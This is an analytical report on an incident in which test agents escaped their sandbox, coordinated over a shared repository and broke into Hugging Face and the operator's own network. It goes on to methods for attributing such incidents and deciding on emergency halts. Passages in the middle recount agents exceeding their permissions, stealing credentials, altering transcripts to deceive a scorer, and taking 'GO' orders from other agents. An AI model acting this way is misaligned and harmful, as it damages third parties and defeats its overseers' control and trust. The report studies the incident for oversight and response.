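The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden piece of text called the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal repository.

In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for one another in that repository. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent doing this, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. According to OpenAI's summary, the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

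On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the repository to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI knew which system was responsible and roughly what it was doing, but evidently didn't think it was dangerous. The technical report gives no reason for the advice, but the test required agents to hack, so some hacking in the wrong place may not have looked alarming.

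Late on 4 July agents overloaded the repository and it stopped working, which looked like an ordinary outage. Less than a day later, on 5 July, responders restoring the repository found an administrator account that nobody had authorised and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI then treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the repository software. It fixed the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and rebuilt the repository, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. In both June and July, OpenAI had correctly identified the system at fault but still let the tests continue. A longer pause after either discovery would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs that began on or after 7 July.

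### What each company believed from 8 to 17 July

On 8 July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and reached the internet without the company noticing. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents obtained the first of Hugging Face's own secrets, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one of its servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* cites a Bloomberg report that a human hacker would have needed weeks to get in.

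Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company locked the agents out on Monday 13 July. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know whose agent had attacked it. It suggested that the agent used either a commercial model with defeated safeguards or an open-weight model. Both explanations were wrong, because OpenAI had reduced its own models' safeguards for a test.

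The agents stole private data from CyberGym, a hacking test closely related to ExploitGym. An investigator might have taken this as a clue and asked who would want the data. But the agents also stole source code and cloud credentials, which would interest a spy or an extortionist just as much.

By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI thought it might have been a victim of the attack, which its own agents had carried out. Nothing publicly known gave Hugging Face a reason to treat the enquiry differently from any other customer's.

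### How the two investigations met

Meanwhile, the agents had continued attacking OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts connected with the repository. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI now knew that its agents had attacked its own systems but had no indication of a connection with Hugging Face.

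On 20 July responders were examining files that the agents had stored on an outside service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had used an account there whose login details had leaked onto the internet. Among the files were credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI got in touch to have them replaced. The conversation produced three matches:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion.
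- The hostname of OpenAI's repository, which is its name on the network, had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same account at Organization 1 had turned up there too.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to that summary, OpenAI realised what had happened when Hugging Face replied that the credentials no longer worked.

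These matches showed that the two companies were almost certainly investigating the same incident, but not who was behind it, because an outsider who had broken into both companies could have left the same credentials, hostname and account. The records of the test runs make that explanation untenable. METR later randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

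The timing also matches. In transcripts from 13 July, agents find that their Hugging Face credentials have stopped working, and Hugging Face says it cut them off that day.

Hugging Face had the hostname, so it might have identified OpenAI itself. The technical report doesn't include when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether anyone there recognised it. Even if someone had, it would have been reasonable to be cautious about blaming OpenAI, because when a well-known company's machine appears in an attack log, the most likely explanation has usually been that someone had hacked that company too.

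OpenAI's investigation linked its agents to the intrusion between 12 and 36 hours after the alert on 19 July, and the company announced its responsibility on 21 July. Finding the other victims took longer. A week later, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI said that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident.

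### Where Reuters and OpenAI differ

A month before the technical report, Reuters published an account based on information from Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and several unnamed people. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* retells it in detail. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

The technical report has since confirmed much of it. The clearest differences are these:

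| | Reuters | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave the test environment | Around 9 July | 8 July |
| First contact between the companies | Around 20 July | 17 July, as a customer |
| What started the internal investigation | Staff found clues in logs on 18–19 July; Reuters could not establish what made them look | An automatic alert on 19 July |
| Earliest warning signs | Earlier cases of odd behaviour, without dates | Late May |

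The two accounts of first contact may not actually conflict, because Reuters' sources could have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own role, which both accounts place on or around 20 July.

The more important question is what started the investigation. Two of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's public post. If staff began searching the logs on 18 July because of that post, Hugging Face's decision to publish helped solve the case. In OpenAI's version, the alert and the stored credentials would have led it to Hugging Face even without the post. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for 18 July, so the published accounts don't show which version is correct.

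Reuters put the delay between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more. That now looks too low, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff saw warning signs in May and June. Counting from the end of May, the delay was nearly eight weeks. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often ran several tests at once, which produced too much data for employees to watch in real time.

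### Stopping the test and then the models

The intervals below run from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first obtained Hugging Face's own secrets. They could instead start on 26 May, when agents in a separate run used strangers' Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the later intrusion.

| Step | Date | Time since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
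| Hugging Face locks the agents out | 13 July | Two to three days |
| OpenAI starts stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Eight and a half days |
| The companies link the two incidents; OpenAI blocks the test completely | 20 July | About nine days |
| Staff report the main model's whole family shut down | By 23 July | About 12 days |
| OpenAI ends training and use of the main model and models derived from it | 25 July | About 14 days |
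| OpenAI finds and shuts down one more copy from the family | 29 July | About 18 days |

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and luck may have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running all at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but doesn't know which one. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

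Locking the agents out protected Hugging Face, but they continued to attack OpenAI for six more days. Only OpenAI could turn them off. It started to do so on 19 July, before it knew about the connection with Hugging Face. To act, it only needed to know that a particular test was causing harm on its own network.

Stopping the models took much longer than stopping the test. OpenAI owned the computers, knew which models to look for and wanted to find them, but it did not find the last known copy from the family until nine days after the agents were linked to the intrusion on 20 July. Staff had reported the family shut down six days before finding that copy. Officials ordering a halt from outside would probably have had to rely on similar reports.

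Shutting down only the main model might not have been enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the repository. Anyone stopping one AI system may also have to remove anything it left behind that other systems could use.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, available to the public. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol and about 95% on an internal research model. METR was using Sol to analyse the transcripts within weeks of the attack. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked supporting systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. If that result holds outside this test, it was reasonable to stop the unsafe test and leave the public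 version of Sol running. However, OpenAI made this measurement itself and had a commercial interest in keeping Sol available.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for responders, who should now pause any activity that triggers an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had given it that rating. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

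### What the agents were trying to do

On 21 July OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion five weeks later.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in early July. Some of their tasks were probably impossible, because the flaw they were told to use could not produce a working attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in the rebuilt repository, and other agents found it and answered. About 1,200 agents eventually used the repository as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

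Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They then put most of their effort into deceiving that scorer, including by altering their own transcripts.

Agents searched Hugging Face for other models' attempts at the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. After one agent got into a server, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in, bringing the total to about 700. METR and Redwood said in a statement that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked "so they could trick it" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

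OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to evade. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

The evidence for this motive is stronger than one agent's reasoning text would be, because the reasoning in many transcripts agrees with the messages agents sent one another and with how they spent their time. But METR relied on AI to sort most of the material, and some agents had other aims. One coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be hosting the programs agents had to attack in the test. OpenAI's August summary still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver, though it also states that many agents already had the right flag.

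### Whether anyone had sanctioned it

The findings support calling the attack unsanctioned. According to METR, the agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, but METR had the transcripts. The agents' orders to attack Hugging Face came from other agents. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed parts of their work to others.

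Some agents acted as if another agent could give them permission. One wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may explain why the agents accepted such messages so readily, but METR did not investigate this.

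Many agents also noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. Recognising that the attack was outside its task was therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent would take part.

People at OpenAI still contributed a great deal. They set impossible tasks, let some agents work for days and left out the safeguards that the company gives its customers. In training, they had unintentionally rewarded models for getting around obstacles in similar ways. On 27 June, the on-call staff also let a run continue after tracing misbehaviour to it. That decision makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had no warning of what its agents might do, although it wasn't approval of an attack on another company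 two weeks later.

So a careful investigator would be highly confident that nobody ordered the attack, and equally confident that OpenAI could have prevented it. An official who heard only that nobody ordered it might wrongly conclude that the models would have behaved the same way in any setting.

### Why this case was unusually easy

OpenAI both ran the agents and provided the model, so it could read the prompts without a court order and didn't have to match a customer's account to a real person. It also had a security team, and it told Hugging Face and the public soon after linking its agents to the intrusion.

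The agents made little effort to hide from people. In the cases METR examined, agents' plans to alter their transcripts were meant to fool the automated scorer. The agents also recorded much of what they were doing in messages to one another, which human hackers would be unlikely to leave on the company's own server.

The alert that started the investigation was partly luck. It came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out, there would have been no alert on 19 July. Hugging Face would still have had the hostname and might have traced it eventually.

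### An anonymous operator or an open model

If an anonymous customer had run the same agents on a commercial model, Hugging Face could still have locked them out on 13 July, but its best leads would have pointed to other victims. The account at Organization 1 and the Modal workspace from which the agents launched part of the attack each belonged to a stranger. There might have been no hostname pointing to the operator, and no company would have called to ask about stolen credentials.

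Once Hugging Face had replaced the credentials, the old ones no longer worked, so it could safely have sent them to the main AI providers and asked them to search recent transcripts for the same strings. A match would have identified the account. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, so even a provider that deleted transcripts after 30 days should still have had them. The providers would also have had to be willing to search.

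If the agents had used an open-weight model on private machines, no provider would have had anything to search, and Hugging Face might never have learned whether a criminal had attacked it or a test had gone wrong. Only the operator could have switched off the agents, and they might have moved on to another target after losing access to Hugging Face.

An honest operator might not have come forward either, because they might never have known their agents were responsible. OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff on call, and it still took a week after the attack ended to find out. A small company or a hobbyist running a similar test could easily miss an attack by its own agents. In August OpenAI predicted that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

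## Weighing competing explanations under time pressure

The traces at Hugging Face were consistent with both a criminal's AI agent and an agent that nobody had told to attack. Investigators who can't prove either explanation can still estimate how likely each one is, and how far a new piece of evidence should change that estimate. For decades, intelligence agencies have taught methods for doing this, and psychologists have tested some of them on working analysts.

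### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought most analysts choose the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. But much of this evidence usually fits other explanations too.

His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

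1. List the possible causes, with help from colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each cause, including anything that should be there but isn't.
3. Draw a table with the causes across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark how well it fits each cause.
4. Remove items that fit every cause, and reconsider how the causes are worded.
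5. Try to disprove each cause. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely every cause is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name future observations that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

For the intrusion at Hugging Face, part of the table might look like this:

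| Evidence | Mundane fault | Human-directed AI use | Unsanctioned AI action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Stolen credentials used to move between clusters | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Decoy activity | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Theft of private data from a hacking test | Against | Fits, but an odd target | Fits |

An analyst could rule out a fault as the whole explanation within minutes. Only the last row helps distinguish between the other two causes, and it is weak evidence given what else the intruder stole. The analyst can still learn from the table that more evidence of the same kind won't settle the matter.

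Step 5 is the most disputed. In later versions of ACH, analysts score each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) but add up only the negative scores. Suppose four clues strongly support human direction and one counts strongly against it, for a total of −2. Another cause with almost no support and one clue counting mildly against it totals −1, so it ranks higher. Heuer ignored support because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable explanation. He called the count only a rough ranking and told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix.

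He also warned against rejecting a cause just because no evidence supports it yet. A competent deceiver leaves little evidence of deception, so an analyst should keep a false flag on the list of possible causes until a proper search has found no sign of one.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has no step for considering how common each cause is, whereas Bayes' rule includes that information. An analyst could therefore fill in the ACH table for a failed telephone network without using the fact that attackers cause few such failures.

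### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the probability of each cause before a piece of evidence arrives with the probability of seeing that evidence if the cause is true:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / total

The total is the sum of P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) over all the causes on the list, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. Heuer suggested P(evidence | cause) as an optional entry for each cell of his table, so an analyst who has filled these in already has one of the two inputs to Bayes' rule.

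Every number in the following example is illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. A company reports an intrusion. The analyst starts with a 50% chance of a mundane fault, meaning that the report is a false alarm like the one in Illinois in 2011. Human-directed AI use gets 49% and unsanctioned AI action 1%. Three pieces of evidence then arrive:

| | Mundane fault | Human-directed AI use | Unsanctioned AI action |
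|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting probability** | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Chance of machine-paced activity | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Updated probability** | 0.3% | 95.8% | 3.9% |
| Chance that the target is test answers and not money | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Updated probability** | 0.2% | 70.8% | 28.9% |
| Chance of a match in a provider's records | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| **Updated probability** | Under 0.001% | 2.7% | 97.3% |

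For the machine-paced activity, the analyst multiplies 0.5 by 0.001, 0.49 by 0.3 and 0.01 by 0.6. The results, 0.0005, 0.147 and 0.006, add up to 0.1535. Unsanctioned AI action accounts for 0.006 of that, or about 4%.

The speed of the activity almost rules out a fault, but it is only twice as likely if the AI acted without sanction as if a person directed it. On the same comparison, the choice of target is ten times as likely and the match is 90 times as likely. Setting aside a fault, the analyst can multiply the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 2, 10 and 90, which gives odds of about 37 to 1 that nobody directed the AI.

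Those numbers apply only if the provider finds a run whose commands match the victim's logs and whose prompts never mention the victim. If a customer had typed in the victim's name, as the operators of GTG-1002 did with their targets, the match would be strong evidence that a person directed the run.

### How the answer depends on the starting figure

The 1% is the hardest number to defend, because nobody knows how often AI agents break into systems without being told to. The next table shows the probability of unsanctioned AI action for four starting figures, with the fault kept at 50%:

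| Starting figure | After the machine-paced activity | After the choice of target | After the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% | 78% |
| 1% | 4% | 29% | 97% |
| 5% | 18% | 69% | 99.5% |

Before the match, the estimated probability that an AI was in charge ranges from 0.4% to 69%. Two competent analysts could agree about everything on the victim's machines and still reach opposite conclusions because they started from different figures. The match brings most of these estimates together, although someone who started at 0.01% would still think a person was probably in charge. An honest report would give the range of estimates.

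The final figure also depends on the other inputs. If the chance of such a match under human direction were 0.1 instead of 0.01, perhaps because attackers often hide their real instructions, the figure would fall from 97% to 79%.

Multiplying these numbers is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known. Suppose the analyst also notices that the intruder ignored customers' payment details. An intruder looking for test answers would have no interest in them, so this adds little or nothing to what the analyst already knew about the target. If the analyst treats it as a new clue with the same likelihoods (0.05, 0.05 and 0.5), the probability of unsanctioned AI action rises from 29% to 80%. The analyst can avoid this double counting by estimating how likely the new observation is given both the cause and the evidence already counted, or by combining related clues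 into one row.

A list that omits the true cause does even more damage, because Bayes' rule always divides 100% of the probability among the causes listed. If Hugging Face had listed only states and hacker groups, its chief executive's first suspects, the calculation could not have produced the right answer. It helps to include "something else" as a cause and to increase its share when the evidence fits none of the others well. The causes also need definitions that don't overlap. Many incidents involve both a human mistake and an AI action, so asking whether anyone ordered or approved the attack separates the causes better than asking whether it was a person or an AI.

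### Stating likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for reporting such estimates. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
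| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the worked example, the estimated likelihood of unsanctioned AI action rises from "almost no chance" after the machine-paced activity to "unlikely" after the choice of target and "almost certain" after the match.

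Analytic confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. At 71%, before the match, the analyst would have written, "It is likely that a person directed this intrusion." "Likely" describes the chance that a person directed it. The analyst should have had low confidence in that judgement because it depended on a guessed starting figure and the victim's logs alone. A reader who knew this would have been less surprised when one phone call from a provider reduced the 71% to 3%. Under the directive, a confidence level and a likelihood must not appear in the same sentence, so the analyst would add a second sentence: "We have low confidence in this judgement because we have not seen any provider's records."

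In practice, likelihood and confidence are hard to keep apart. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019 and made public five years later, calls them distinct but related. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but not almost certain with low confidence. The paper reports that agencies have disagreed about what confidence levels mean, that senior readers have found them confusing, and that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but soon dropped the experiment.

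Readers don't reliably interpret the likelihood terms as intended either. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed an earlier experiment with a fairer measure of agreement and still concluded that agencies' current methods don't give writers and readers a shared understanding of the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested scales based on how people already use the words, and readers understood these better than the official American and British intelligence scales.

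Stating probabilities as numbers is a simpler solution. Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words, numbers and both together on 1,202 people. Senders and receivers agreed better with either format that included numbers than with words alone. Investigators should therefore write "about 70%", with or without the word "likely", in an incident report for an official who has only minutes to read it.

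### Testing the methods on analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and were told to use it. The others worked however they liked and were trained afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and had 12 clues about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. They also knew how common each clue was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the most likely tribe a probability of 46%.

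| | ACH group | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues as relevant | 92% | 68% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

The training made analysts more thorough but not more accurate, and far fewer of them used the population shares. In the ACH group, 64% reached a conclusion that matched their own table, compared with all 16 of the other analysts for whom Dhami and colleagues could check this.

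Afterwards the same analysts estimated the probability of each of the four tribes. Their estimates should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The typical estimate was off by 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the other, compared with 33 for random numbers. With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that ACH has no large benefit than that it does harm.

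The ACH group was much better at judging which clues were informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But their estimates were no better, perhaps because adding up minus signs is a poor way to combine clues of different strengths.

Rescaling each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% helped more than the training did. If an analyst gives a fault 30%, human direction 80% and unsanctioned AI action 50%, the total is 160%, so dividing each figure by 1.6 gives 19%, 50% and 31%. In the experiment, this correction reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 13. A more complicated correction reduced it to 15, and averaging those corrected estimates across all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging the estimates of just three analysts achieved much of the gain.

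I expect averaging to help less in some real incidents. In this task, averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' estimates, because averages tend towards the middle and the true probabilities were not extreme. When the right answer is 97%, moving towards the middle could make an estimate worse. But averaging the analysts' estimates also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' combined judgement contained some information.

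### What defenders of the method say

In 2000 Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Later results have been less encouraging. In an experiment with 191 law students, for example, those who learned ACH were no better at looking for evidence that might clear a suspect than those who had only read about cognitive bias.

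A common objection to the British experiment is that real intelligence problems are much messier. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with neat evidence is unlikely to help with ambiguous or deceptive evidence. I find this only partly convincing, because the task supplied all four possible answers and so couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of a cause they would otherwise have missed. In Illinois, a rule requiring the fusion center's staff to list innocent explanations might have prompted them to phone the contractor.

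The ACH group's rankings were also no better than the other group's, which weakens the defence that ACH is meant to rank explanations and not to produce exact probabilities. A better defence is that hardly anyone followed the instructions. Only five of the 25 ACH analysts relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as the method requires. The experiment therefore mostly tested what people do after half a day of training, which may be more relevant to an agency deciding what to teach.

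The bias that ACH is supposed to correct may also be less common among analysts than Heuer believed. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets compared pairs of explanations without using ACH, about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides and only about a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone.

Investigators could reasonably keep the table, since it records their reasoning and can help them notice causes missing from the list, but use rough probabilities instead of counting minus signs.

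### Whether experts and AI models agree on causes

Experts may classify the same AI incident differently even when they have all the evidence. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and classified each by severity, type of risk, legal category and cause, including whether the harm was intentional. Eight AI models did the same.

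The reviewers' agreement was only "fair" on severity, at 0.31, and "moderate" on the legal category, at 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cause was the easiest classification for the models. Each incident had three ratings for cause, and all eight models matched the reviewers' agreed answers more often than the reviewers had matched each other.

That doesn't mean the models were better than the experts, because the study compared the models' answers with those the reviewers agreed on after discussion, but compared the reviewers' answers with each other before discussion. A reviewer's own first answers would probably also match the agreed ones more often than they matched the other reviewer's, since two reviewers who disagree usually settle on one of their original answers. Ten incidents is also a very small sample.

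When the models repeated the task, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. Investigators who use a model for this should run it several times and treat changing answers as a sign that the evidence is unclear.

All ten incidents came from a database of AI incidents, so nobody had to decide whether AI was involved. The reviewers also worked from finished reports. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how well experts or models would do on the first day of an investigation, when logs are incomplete and an ordinary fault has not been ruled out.

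### Working in hours

There is very little evidence about how well any of these methods work under a deadline. The British analysts finished their task in a morning or an afternoon, so people can at least complete an ACH table in that time when given all the evidence. But the experiment did not compare shorter and longer deadlines, and no new evidence arrived partway through. ODNI requires analysis to reach decision-makers in time to act on it and tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, but it gives no figures for how much accuracy they lose by hurrying.

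In a few minutes, three people could separately estimate the probability of each cause, adjust their figures to add up to 100%, and average them. They could repeat this whenever important evidence arrived, so that an official deciding on an emergency halt would have current estimates. Nobody appears to have tested this on a live AI incident.

Getting the evidence takes longer. In the worked example, the speed of the attack is only twice as likely under one explanation as under the other, and another day spent studying it would not change that, whereas the provider's match is 90 times as likely. So investigators should spend part of the first hour working out which missing evidence would change the estimate most, and ask for it straight away. At Hugging Face, that evidence was in OpenAI's records.

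## Whether an emergency halt should wait for the cause

Officials may have to decide whether to order an emergency halt when they have only an early estimate of the cause, and one phone call from a provider could overturn that estimate. Several research organisations have run role-playing exercises that put officials and analysts in roughly this position.

### Exercises with an unknown attacker

The American research institute RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to decide what to advise the president. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues published the results that October in *Infinite Potential* (2025).

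In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents have since spread around the world and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

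What participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

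The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Participants in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. They also wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was an accident.

But they also discussed "no-regret" responses, meaning measures worth taking whoever was behind the attack. These included strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Defences and plans are fairly safe choices, but isolating a data centre could be a serious mistake if it turned out to be uninvolved and a hospital depended on it. Smith and colleagues do not estimate the harm such mistakes could cause.

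Because the participants did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive responses and towards preventive action that would itself be disruptive. In a real crisis, the pressure for a halt could therefore be strongest when officials know least about the cause.

The participants also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. The companies that make and run the machines would have had to help, and some are abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, in case a compromised system could no longer be shut down remotely.

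*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. The officials still spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. The officials knew that people were directing the attacks, but this did not settle whether to act or give them a way to stop the attacks.

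An exercise in Washington in April 2025 was closer to the American one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. One said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The institute ran a second exercise in June. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the two exercises confirmed a gap in knowledge about what losing control of an AI could entail.

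Role-play is good for finding out what people worry about and which tools they lack, but it can't show whether their chosen responses would have worked or how long a real attribution would take. At RAND the organisers announced the correct cause after one fictional week, and nobody had to deal with the consequences of blaming the wrong country or of an unnecessary shutdown. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, so the results are weak evidence of what a serving government would do. RAND is considering future runs in which participants can attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those with the first four might show how much decisions change when attribution is faster.

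### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple model of the decision counts only the damage that a halt prevents if AI is responsible. A fuller one also counts what the halt achieves if AI is not responsible. Let *p* be the probability that AI is the cause, *L* the loss that a halt avoids if it is, *s* the loss that a halt avoids if it isn't, and *C* the cost of the halt. Then halting pays if

*p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *s* > *C*.

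Suppose that isolating the affected servers costs 1 and avoids a loss of 10 whoever is responsible. *L* and *s* are then equal, so the left side is 10 for every value of *p*, and there is no reason to wait for an attribution. Hugging Face's response in July 2026 was of this kind. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* describes how the company closed the flaws that had let the intruder run code, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials. All of these steps would have been right against a human criminal too.

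Stopping a whole class of models, by contrast, may prevent a great deal of harm if AI is the cause, but it does nothing about a burned-out pump or a faulty database file. Here *L* is large and *s* is close to zero, so the decision depends heavily on *p*.

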